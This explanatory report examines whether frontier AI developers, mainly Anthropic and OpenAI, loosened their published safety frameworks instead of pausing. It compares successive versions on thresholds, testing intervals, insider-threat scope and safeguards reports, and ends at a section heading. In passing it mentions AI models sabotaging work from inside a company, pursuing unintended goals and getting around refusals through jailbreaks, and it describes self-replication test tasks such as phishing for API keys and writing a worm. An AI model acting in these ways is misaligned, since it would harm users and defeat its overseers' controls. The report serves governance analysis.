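# Do frontier AI developers lower their own safety requirements instead of pausing?

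## What did developers promise to do if their safeguards were not ready?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A safety framework is a policy in which a developer publishes the protections it will apply as its models become able to do more harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first one in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with similar policies and noted that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on them.

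Some of these policies included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards were not ready. Such a promise is easy to keep while models are weak. Developers have since rewritten their frameworks, and Anthropic had done so eight times by July 2026. The dispute is over whether they made these changes because they had learned something or because the old rule would soon have restricted them.

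### How the if-then form works

A framework is a set of conditional rules: if a model reaches a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before training it further, using it or releasing it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the first three frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found that they covered abilities including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that replicates itself or automates AI research. The safeguards are security measures, which protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and deployment measures, such as refusals and monitoring, which limit what users can get out of the model.

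The bioweapons rule in version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows how the parts work together. Anthropic (2023) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. By catastrophe, Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even a model that refused dangerous requests would need ASL-3 safeguards if extra training costing less than 1% of the original training could bring the ability out, because someone who stole the model could remove its refusals for about that much.

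To get warning before a model reached the threshold, Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in technique. It aimed for the tests to trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. If a model fell just short of triggering one test, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next and still be only about two thirds of the dangerous level.

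If a test triggered the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had to meet a security standard before training further. Criminals and other non-state attackers had to be unlikely to steal the weights, and a state had to be able to do so only at significant expense. Before deploying the model, even internally, Anthropic had to have world-class experts spend many dozens of hours per topic trying, and failing, to extract dangerous help. It also had to run automated misuse detection.

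Anthropic said that if its security was not ready, it would pause training and study the test result. If the model was close to the danger level, training would stay stopped until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately and its executives would decide whether to delete them. If the analysis showed that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new test, amend the policy with its board's approval and resume training. The first framework therefore already allowed a developer to change the standard during a pause, for a reason that might be sound but that the developer itself would judge.

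### The stopping clauses of 2023 and 2024

In its RSP of 19 September 2023, Anthropic made a general promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. It also pledged to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It named one exception, an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and said it would loosen its rules in that case only in consultation with governments.

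Anthropic's promise to pause was firm, though people have since argued about how firm. Its policy said that following the ASL scheme "implies" a commitment to pause, and another early statement, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said that the system "implicitly requires" one. But Anthropic treated the commitment as more than an implication when it described the policy to others. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's interest in such policies, calls the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP". A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarized the 2023 text as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

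OpenAI wrote its rule in terms of the risk left over after safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, the company graded models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It scored each model twice, before and after mitigation. Two bars followed:

- "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed."
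- Only models with a post-mitigation score of "high" or below "can be developed further".

OpenAI could still release a model with "high" raw ability if safeguards brought its score down to "medium", and it noted that restricting access to trusted parties might be enough. A separate limit applied during training. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical scenarios, staff forecast that a model will reach "critical" cyber risk within six months, and the company does not continue training it until safeguards can hold the score at "high".

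These rules were firm, but OpenAI had a good deal of discretion in applying them. The company would continue building capabilities at the critical level only "if we can reasonably assure ourselves" that it was safe. Its leaders made the final decision and could act without its internal Safety Advisory Group, although the board could overrule the leaders. OpenAI called pausing a "last resort (but potentially necessary) option" and its estimates of the thresholds "speculative". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was glad that the document was a beta and open to revision, but warned that it relied on "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics". In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) repeated both rules but put the word "currently" in front. It revised the framework two months later.

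Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, is closer to a statement of intent. If a model set off the warning tests before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise set of tests. The company aimed to ensure that no model reached a dangerous level without suitable security, or was released to users at that level without suitable deployment measures. The first version listed the thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and grades of security and deployment measures, but left matching the two lists to later work. It therefore did not specify, for example, which safeguards a model would need if it could help amateurs make a known biological weapon.

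DeepMind openly called its framework exploratory in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). It hoped to have the framework fully in force by early 2025, and said that the response to a triggered test should weigh benefits against risks. One reader posted a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

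The broadest promise came at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the same set of commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

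The duty to stop is stated as plainly as anything in the companies' own policies. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", so how strict that duty was depended on the company's own framework. The signatories also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they published the changes and their reasons.

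People interpreted the promise differently from the first day. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed a promise by the companies to "halt their models" in cases of extreme risk and not to resume until they had made them safe. Anna Makanju of OpenAI was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science".

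### The charge and the reply

The strongest version of the charge is that a developer keeps a safety requirement only until it becomes burdensome, then rewrites it to fit what the developer can do. A May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum made this charge in its title, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, just before Anthropic released the first model to trigger its ASL-3 protections. Critics repeated the accusation more forcefully in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Williams and Freund, who on balance defend that change, concede that Anthropic had given the impression that the commitment was binding and had failed to correct it.

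Developers give two separate defenses for lowering their requirements instead of pausing. The first is that the original requirements were guesses, and revising them is part of learning. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was "building the airplane while flying it", and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company always meant the policy to be "a living document". The second is that it does no good for one developer to pause alone. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

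The 2023 texts support the first reply much better than the second. Both Anthropic and OpenAI announced from the start that they would revise their thresholds, so a revision does not by itself break a promise. But in a footnote to the first RSP, Anthropic ruled out using other companies' language models as the baseline for judging its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that if other models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". A developer that later points to its rivals may have a good argument, but in Anthropic's case it is an argument for changing the original promise rather than a way to interpret it.

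### Five ways a bar can move

Developers make different kinds of changes to their frameworks. The examples below all come from Anthropic, mainly because it publishes a log of its changes, so they are not evidence that it has changed its safety requirements more than other companies have. Unless another source is named, the descriptions are Anthropic's own, from that log.

1. The developer redefines the threshold. In 2023 a model that succeeded at half of a set of self-replication tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic made this a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it no longer believed that such abilities called for ASL-3.
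2. The developer redefines the safeguard. In May 2025 Anthropic took sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working under a state's control, off the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. Until then it had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated of the state-controlled ones.
3. The developer softens the duty to stop. Threshold and safeguard can both stay as they were while a missing safeguard no longer halts anything. Williams and Freund describe the rewrite of February 2026 partly in these terms: the pause commitment went, and the protections already in place stayed.
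4. A rule becomes a judgement. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to make a case that a model was far enough from the threshold. The sixfold buffer gave way to informal estimates.
5. The duty comes to depend on rivals. The emergency exception of 2023 covered little short of a rogue state. In the second version, Williams and Freund note, Anthropic widened it to any developer that had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

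A change of any of these kinds can also make a framework stricter. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. A looser text also sometimes describes the danger better than the one it replaced. The type of revision therefore doesn't show whether a developer lowered its safety requirements. Determining that requires asking five questions about each revision.

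1. Did it come just before the old rule would have applied? Timing is suggestive and no more than that, because developers learn most about a threshold as their models approach it. An honest correction and a convenient one will tend to arrive in the same month.
2. Did it ask for less? The test is to take one model and one set of safeguards and see whether the new text permits something that the old one forbade.
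3. What evidence did the developer offer? Test results showing that a threshold was in the wrong place count for more than a statement that the old rule was too rigid. Evidence that a safeguard is expensive is a reason of a different sort, since it bears on what the developer can do and leaves the danger where it was.
4. Did the developer disclose the change? The Seoul signatories promised public updates with reasons, and Anthropic promised in 2023 to record any change in the policy before acting on it.
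5. Can outsiders check what replaced it? Anyone with access to the records can verify whether a company tested its model after a fourfold increase in compute. Whether it has made a "strong argument" for safety, the standard that Anthropic now recommends to the whole industry, depends on who is reading. When the only reader with all the facts is the company, it is, as Williams and Freund put it, "grading its own homework".

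## Were the first thresholds guesses that had to be corrected?

Anthropic wrote its first thresholds in September 2023, before anyone had built a model that reached them. It based its safety levels on biosafety levels, which cover dangerous organisms that already exist, but acknowledged that its own higher levels described systems "that have never been built before". It had to guess what a dangerous model would be able to do, which tests would detect those abilities and how much protection would be enough, and some of those guesses were bound to be wrong.

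Developers' best argument for revising their requirements is that the first thresholds were guesses that had to be corrected. Anthropic's three revisions between October 2024 and May 2025 are a good test of this argument because Anthropic published each version along with its reasons.

### How a first guess can go wrong

A threshold that is too strict makes a developer delay a model or add protection against a danger that doesn't exist, while one that is too lax allows the developer to release a dangerous model with weak protections. A threshold can also be untestable, so the developer can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

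Anthropic's 2023 test for self-replication was a rough first attempt. Anthropic published five sample tasks, called them placeholders, and said they would "almost certainly change substantially". One task was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service at a misspelt web address and collect customers' access keys. Another was to write a worm that would spread to badly protected machines, and a third was an ordinary programming job, adding an administrator's page to a common web toolkit. Each task was meant to take a human specialist two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, on a budget of roughly $1,000 per try, and it triggered the ASL-3 safeguards if it passed half the tasks.

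Anthropic did not yet have a test for its biological weapons threshold. It still had to work out with outside experts which attacks to worry about and which abilities would make them easier. It defined the threshold as a "substantial" increase in the risk of catastrophe, without giving a number. *Responsible Scaling*, a review of the early policies by the think tank IAPS, recommended defining thresholds as an amount of absolute risk above a baseline. Its example was a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. A number like that would have made clearer how much danger a developer was willing to accept, but it would not have made the threshold easier to test, since no one knows how to measure so small a chance of something that has never happened.

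Experience has since supported the worry about testing. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but they were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. The company noted that developers have released more powerful models by the time such a study finishes.

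The early thresholds were guesses, and Anthropic said so when it published them, so the general argument holds up. But it doesn't establish which way the corrections should go. If the errors were honest, some rules should have turned out too lax and needed tightening. The argument also doesn't justify every change, however large. In 2023 Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new level or slightly modifying a test.

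Under the first policy, Anthropic could rewrite a test that proved too cautious, but only during a pause and after studying the model that had triggered the test. Anthropic's changelog doesn't list a triggered test as the reason for any change in the next three revisions.

### The replication threshold becomes a checkpoint

Version 2.0 of the RSP took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a "more flexible and nuanced approach" that kept the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

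In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the replication test with a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. A model would reach the checkpoint when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By then Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard, and would publish an update on its progress.

Anthropic explained in its changelog that it had picked the original threshold to have one in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. Its later view that such abilities did not call for ASL-3 is plausible, partly because it had written much the same thing in its first policy, in 2023. Anthropic judged then that a model at this level would be unlikely to survive in the real world, or to get past even simple measures against stealing its own weights. The replication risk, which Anthropic called small,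 was that someone might steal the model and that later improvements in technique might then allow it to survive and spread.

But Anthropic had designed the test to trigger early, choosing the 50% pass mark to create a safety buffer. A model that reached the mark without being dangerous would therefore have been a sign that the test was working. Finding that real danger lay further off is only weak evidence that the threshold was in the wrong place. A critic could reasonably say that Anthropic removed the early warning because it would come before the danger, even though that was its purpose.

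Anthropic had predicted in 2023 that its ASL-3 requirements might start to matter "in the next year or two", and it made this change thirteen months later. The new text requires less, since a model could now pass the tasks and continue training under ASL-2 protections. Anthropic disclosed the change fully and explained it, but the changelog gives a change of belief as the reason and includes no test results. Outsiders would find the new rule harder to check, because the old tasks had published pass marks and the new rule refers to "a wide range" of tasks without giving any.

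On the whole, Anthropic was probably right about the danger, but it lowered the requirement and replaced a measurable rule with a vaguer one.

### Six months between tests, and no fixed buffer

In 2023, Anthropic set a rule requiring tests every three months to catch any capability gains from fine-tuning and better tools after a model's main training. In version 2.0, it lengthened the interval to six months and kept its separate rule requiring tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and over improving their methods.

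Anthropic's rule requiring tests every three months was already binding when the company extended the interval to six, so it had experience to draw on. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed some evaluations three days late during the policy's first year. That delay is trivial, and better tests every six months may well catch more than hurried ones every three. But Anthropic made the change because of what its staff could manage. It could have hired more testers and kept the interval, and nothing in its explanation suggests that models were improving more slowly than it had assumed.

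In the same revision, Anthropic replaced the sixfold safety buffer with informal estimates. It said the science of testing was "not currently mature enough" to determine exactly how large a buffer should be. That seems correct, but it is an odd reason to drop the number, because people who don't know how large a safety margin needs to be usually choose a generous one.

The two changes also interact. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after training were worth about a threefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, they would multiply effective compute by about 1.3 in three months and about 1.7 in six. If a model just short of triggering a test also gained the full fourfold increase from training, its effective compute could grow about 5.3 times before the next test on the old schedule, which is within the sixfold buffer. On the new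 schedule it could grow about 6.9 times, which is more than the buffer would have covered. Both the estimate and this arithmetic are rough, but they show that the longer interval called for a larger margin, while Anthropic removed the fixed margin.

Anthropic put other protections in its place. It now had to assess whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even with widely available improvements, and it promised to leave some headroom in case someone stole or modified the model in the months after testing. If a model was only just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. These protections depend on judgment, and the policy doesn't require the officer to use that power.

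### Outcomes in place of listed controls

Anthropic also rewrote the ASL-3 safeguards. The 2023 policy listed controls, while version 2.0 describes what the controls have to achieve. Anthropic made this change so it could adapt its protections as it learned more about the risks. The table compares some of the wording.

| Subject | 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert attempts to extract dangerous help | World-class experts, at least many dozens of hours per topic | Realistic attackers "highly unlikely" to succeed consistently; no set hours or pass mark |
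| Fixing newly found weaknesses | Promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur | Promptly enough that attackers gain no meaningful advantage |
| Keeping records of use | At least 30 days | Whatever is necessary |
| Use inside the company | Same expert testing as for customers | Access controls and monitoring |
| Spending on security | "Funding for substantial capacity" | Roughly 5–10% of employees expected to work on security or related tasks |

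There are good reasons to regulate by outcome rather than by a fixed list of measures. A company can spend a hundred hours on expert testing and learn little, or keep records for 30 days and never look at them. A fixed list can also tie the company to a worse method after a better one appears. An outcome standard can be stricter than a list, because a company that has done everything on the list must still do more if attackers get through.

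An outcome standard only works if someone can tell whether a developer has achieved the outcome. Under version 2.0, Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the report behind it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. Other outsiders would see a summary. Whether Anthropic has made a "compelling case" under version 2.0 is harder to check than the number of hours its experts spent, which a reader of the 2023 policy could have asked for.

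The change for internal use matters most here because it does more than remove detail. A model that Anthropic used only inside the company would no longer have to pass the expert testing. A different standard may be sensible, since the company's staff are a smaller and better-known group than the public. But Anthropic listed the change under a heading about "clarified" requirements, even though the new rule allows something that the 2023 rule forbade.

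### What version 2.0 added

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only been removing requirements that got in its way. A model would cross the threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. Such a model would need at least ASL-3 security. In its changelog, Anthropic explained that such models could lead to advances too fast for anyone to evaluate the risks.

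The definition of "dramatically" shows how much guesswork a new threshold involves. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used for frontier training grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024, that better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8 a year, and that improvements after training contributed a factor of 3. The product is about 35, so two years of progress in one would be 35 times 35, or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. It has since rewritten this threshold several times, and in 2026 it admitted that the idea had been hard to turn into a usable definition.

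A less visible change imposed stricter requirements immediately. From October 2024, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could make the case that the model was far enough below it. By Anthropic's account, it has several times been unsure whether a model had passed a threshold and has applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This rule, which relied on judgment, may have been stricter in practice than one that applied only once a model passed a preset test.

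The changelog describes only the most notable changes, and it leaves out at least three that a critic would want to know about:

- In 2023 the misuse threshold covered any deliberate catastrophe, and the ASL-3 expert testing had to include cybersecurity. In version 2.0 the misuse threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks moved to a list of abilities that "may require" stronger safeguards after further study.
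- If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, executives could now approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Only if that failed would Anthropic withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it expected such steps to be rare. It would still pause the training of equally capable models until its security met the standard.
- Anthropic put its wider exception for rivals' behavior in a footnote.

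Anthropic published the full text, so it hid none of this, but its changelog described the routine changes more fully than the new exceptions.

### March 2025: the promise to define the next level first

In 2023 Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and left the higher levels for later. It promised to define the dangerous abilities for ASL-4, and the tests for detecting them, before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3. This was meant to ensure that the next threshold was set before anyone knew how capable each new model would be.

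Version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, dropped the promise. Anthropic argued that a model might be advanced in biology but ordinary in AI research, so defining a whole level of capability thresholds at once would add needless complexity. It said it would instead reconsider the full list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In version 2.2, Anthropic promises to add any further thresholds "in parallel with" upgrading a model to stronger protections.

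Anthropic has a point about the levels, and the old promise had become awkward anyway after October 2024, when the company stopped writing tests into the policy. But it could have kept the promise for each threshold separately, by setting the next threshold for biology before training a model that might reach the current one. Instead, it gave up the rule that it must set the next threshold before training such a model. A developer that sets a new threshold while preparing a particular model for release knows roughly where that model will fall relative to it.

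In the same revision, Anthropic partly kept the promise it was removing. It expected that models crossing its new threshold for helping state weapons programmes would need ASL-4 protections. It also split the AI research threshold in two. A model that could automate the work of an entry-level researcher would need ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, enough to stop a state from stealing the weights.

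When Anthropic split the threshold in two, it tightened the security requirements for dramatic acceleration and loosened them for the automated researcher. In October 2024 it had set ASL-3 security as the minimum for either ability and said it expected to require protection against states, "especially" for dramatic acceleration. Five months later it made that protection a firm minimum for dramatic acceleration and dropped the expectation for the automated researcher. Anthropic described the change as separating the thresholds and adding detail, which is accurate but omits that one of them had become less demanding.

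Anthropic published version 2.1 fifty-two days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The company had very likely begun training the model by then, so the 2023 rule would already have required the ASL-4 definitions. Anthropic described the dangerous abilities but included no warning tests in the policy and left the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update. In February 2026 it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

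### May 2025: which employees count as a threat

The smallest edit drew some of the sharpest criticism. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote on insiders, the employees who might steal a model's weights.

In the old footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and made an exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the promise to "basic insider risk".

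The word "sophisticated" in the new exclusion is misleading, because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and insiders without access are basic. An engineer with no special skill at theft therefore counts as sophisticated if the job involves working with the weights. The footnote doesn't give the number of employees this covers, which depends on access rules that the policy leaves to the company.

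An engineer with standing access might copy the weights and sell them to a criminal group. The old wording included this engineer in the insider risk that Anthropic had promised to mitigate, or at least did not list the engineer as an exception. The new wording puts the engineer out of scope, so the revision requires less of Anthropic.

The change on state-controlled insiders is smaller than it looks. The main text of version 2.0 already put state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic out of scope, and it gave "insider compromise" as an example. Extending the footnote to all state-controlled insiders brought it closer to that text. The important new exclusion covers employees with access who work for themselves, for criminals or for a rival company.

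Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the thresholds that called for ASL-3 security. For biological and similar weapons, it argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets around a model's refusals) was more likely to allow this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights in any case. For automated AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the AI from inside the company, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

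These reasons concern the danger rather than the cost, which counts in their favor. The argument about research is fairly convincing. A company worried about what its model might do on the company's own computers should focus on monitoring it.

The argument about weapons is weaker. One thief can put a model into many hands, because anyone who has a copy of the weights can make another. If the engineer in the example posted the weights online, a great many people would soon have the unguarded model that Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic's reasoning works better if a thief would keep the weights or sell them to a single buyer. In the changelog, Anthropic doesn't discuss which of these a thief is more likely to do, or estimate how likely theft is.

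The reasoning also differs from what Anthropic had written before. In 2023 Anthropic justified ASL-3 security by saying that a single "malicious or careless actor" might steal a model and use it, creating "a significant risk of catastrophe". It also planned to require several people to approve sensitive actions, a standard defense against one dishonest employee. The company may have learned something between 2023 and 2025 that made a lone thief less worrying, but it didn't say what.

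Anthropic recorded the change in its log, with the old wording and the reasons. On its public updates page, it called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote". The Effective Altruism Forum post that accused the company of "quietly backpedalling" appeared the same month. "Quietly" is partly fair, because although Anthropic kept its promise to publish and record changes, "minor" understates a revision that removed every employee with access to the weights from the potential thieves the security standard is meant to stop.

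Outsiders have little chance of checking whether the new scope is adequate. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but under its 2024 policy the reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures and does not judge the substance of its decisions. The reviewer could confirm that the board approved the new footnote without assessing whether the change was wise.

### A sound reason on a convenient date

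The date of the insider change looks bad, but honest corrections also tend to come just before a rule first applies. That is when engineers have to decide exactly whom the security system must stop, and they discover that the old wording was careless.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 90% of self-serving changes come in the last weeks before a deadline, as do 60% of honest corrections. A last-minute change then multiplies the odds of a self-serving motive by 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should now put the self-serving one at 60%, which is a reason to look more closely.

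Both explanations can also be true. Anthropic's staff might have concluded months earlier that insider threats mattered little at ASL-3, but had no cause to amend the footnote until it threatened to delay a release. In that case, their stated reason would be sincere, and the deadline would explain why they acted when they did.

Even an honest developer will find more of its overly strict rules than its overly lax ones, because overly strict rules cause delays and complaints within the company, while overly lax rules cause no trouble until something goes wrong. Its requirements will therefore drift downward unless someone is responsible for looking for rules that are too lax.

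Anthropic's revisions partly fit that pattern. The thresholds it added were for abilities its models were not yet thought to have, such as helping a state's weapons programme or doubling the pace of AI progress. Most of the rules it relaxed already applied or soon would: the testing interval, the replication test, the detailed ASL-3 controls and the insider footnote. The main exception, the shift in the burden of proof, is important because it took effect at once and made it harder for Anthropic to keep a model at ASL-2.

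Some kinds of evidence would show better than timing whether a change corrected a mistake or was made for convenience. Dated internal documents could show whether Anthropic analyzed insider theft before or after it planned the release of Claude Opus 4. A record of staff proposals that the company rejected would show whether anyone had argued for tightening a rule that was about to apply. It would also help to see whether a requirement returns once the reason for dropping it no longer holds. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would strengthen its insider protections as it prepared for higher security levels. By July 2026, it was recommending that any developer whose AI could automate research guard against malicious insiders who have the highest level of access, including the chief executive. However, it no longer promised to meet its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

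It would be most useful to know whether Anthropic's security met the requirement in the old footnote on 13 May 2025. If it did, the amendment gained the company nothing, and the charge that it changed the rule for convenience mostly fails. If it didn't, Anthropic would have had to delay Claude Opus 4, find interim measures that gave the same assurance, or change the rule, and it changed the rule. In the changelog, Anthropic explains why insiders with access pose little danger at ASL-3, but not whether it could have stopped them.

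## What did OpenAI change in its 2025 framework?

OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework on 15 April 2025, shortly before it released its o3 model. Anthropic had revised its policy a few clauses at a time, but OpenAI rewrote nearly everything at once, including the dangers it tracks, the tests it runs and the conditions for going ahead. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), attributes the changes to the company's own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field.

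The old rules had not yet held back a release. OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. So it made these changes when its rules were about to affect its releases.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a twelve-entry log of what the company calls the key changes. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on this log because it is incomplete, and a comparison of the old and new frameworks confirms that it is. In the table below, "lower" means that the new framework permits something the old one forbade, or drops something OpenAI had promised to do.

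| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | OpenAI's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical | It made no practical use of the lower two | Clearer |
| Releasing a High model | Safeguards must bring its score down to medium | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Retesting the safeguarded model was a flawed method | Vaguer |
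| Developing a Critical model | Safeguards must bring its score down to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | None for the new wording | Halt kept, standard left blank |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Does not fit the criteria for severe harm | Lower |
| Self-replication | Critical | Research category | Understanding of the threat is immature | Lower |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Full study requires classified information | Lower |
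| Choosing dangers to track | Continuous search for "unknown unknowns" | Five published criteria | Focus on the risks that matter most | Clearer but narrower |
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including at each doubling of effective compute | Before each covered deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it | Frequent releases need tests that scale | Lower |
| Fine-tuned versions | Always tested | Tested if, for example, OpenAI will release the weights | Tests should match attackers' expected access | Lower |
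| Outside checks | Independent audits of tests and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI deems it warranted and it is feasible | None | Lower |
| Emergency drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | No commitment | Continuous adversarial testing is more durable | Lower |
| Safeguards Reports | None | Required | Safety will depend more on safeguards | Higher |
| Use inside OpenAI | "Deployment" means external release | Major internal agents also covered | Models increasingly act on their own | Higher |
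| Rivals' releases | No exception | Safeguards adjustable on four conditions | A rival's release can raise the baseline risk | Lower |

### Judging safeguards at High

In biology, a "medium" score under the 2023 framework meant that a safeguarded model could help existing experts make a known weapon, but couldn't give someone with an introductory biology course enough help to make one. OpenAI has not given a comparably specific definition of "sufficiently minimize."

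OpenAI's 2025 framework changed the rules for releasing "high risk" models less than Fortune reported. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would now consider releasing such models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, and that it had previously ruled out anything above medium. But the old limit applied to the score after safeguards, so in both versions OpenAI responds to a dangerous ability by adding safeguards and then releasing the model. Mowshowitz called the new rules "a rather large retreat on the commitments", but conceded that at High they were "not a functional change".

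OpenAI did change how it decides whether the safeguards work. In 2023 it planned to run the same capability tests before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI calls this approach flawed in its change log but doesn't explain why. One flaw is that a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a test about pathogens, even if a determined user could get around the refusals. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI examines each safeguard separately.

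OpenAI records the results in a Safeguards Report, which should list the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. It can argue that users can't extract the dangerous ability, that monitors would catch them before they did unacceptable harm, or that it gives access only to people it trusts. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the report and recommends whether to go ahead.

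This takes more work than producing a second test score, but it addresses the actual danger better. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, calls the new version "clearly better" overall and its structure more sensible. It also identifies the central weakness. The sections on safeguards barely indicate how confident OpenAI has to be, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". A reader can check that a report covers each route to harm, but can't tell from the framework how much remaining risk would be too much.

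The 2025 framework has stricter rules for internal use. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI now requires safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) before deploying it internally on a large scale. The 2023 version had one sentence on alignment, which applied only to Critical risks. Internal rules matter because a capable model that writes a company's code may endanger the company before any customer sees the model.

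However, for a model that reaches High in AI self-improvement, the table of specific safeguards has no such entry and lists only security controls. Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI would be willing to sell access to such a model. The text doesn't plainly allow that, because the general rule still calls for sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys any High model, but OpenAI doesn't say what those safeguards would be.

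### The halt at Critical

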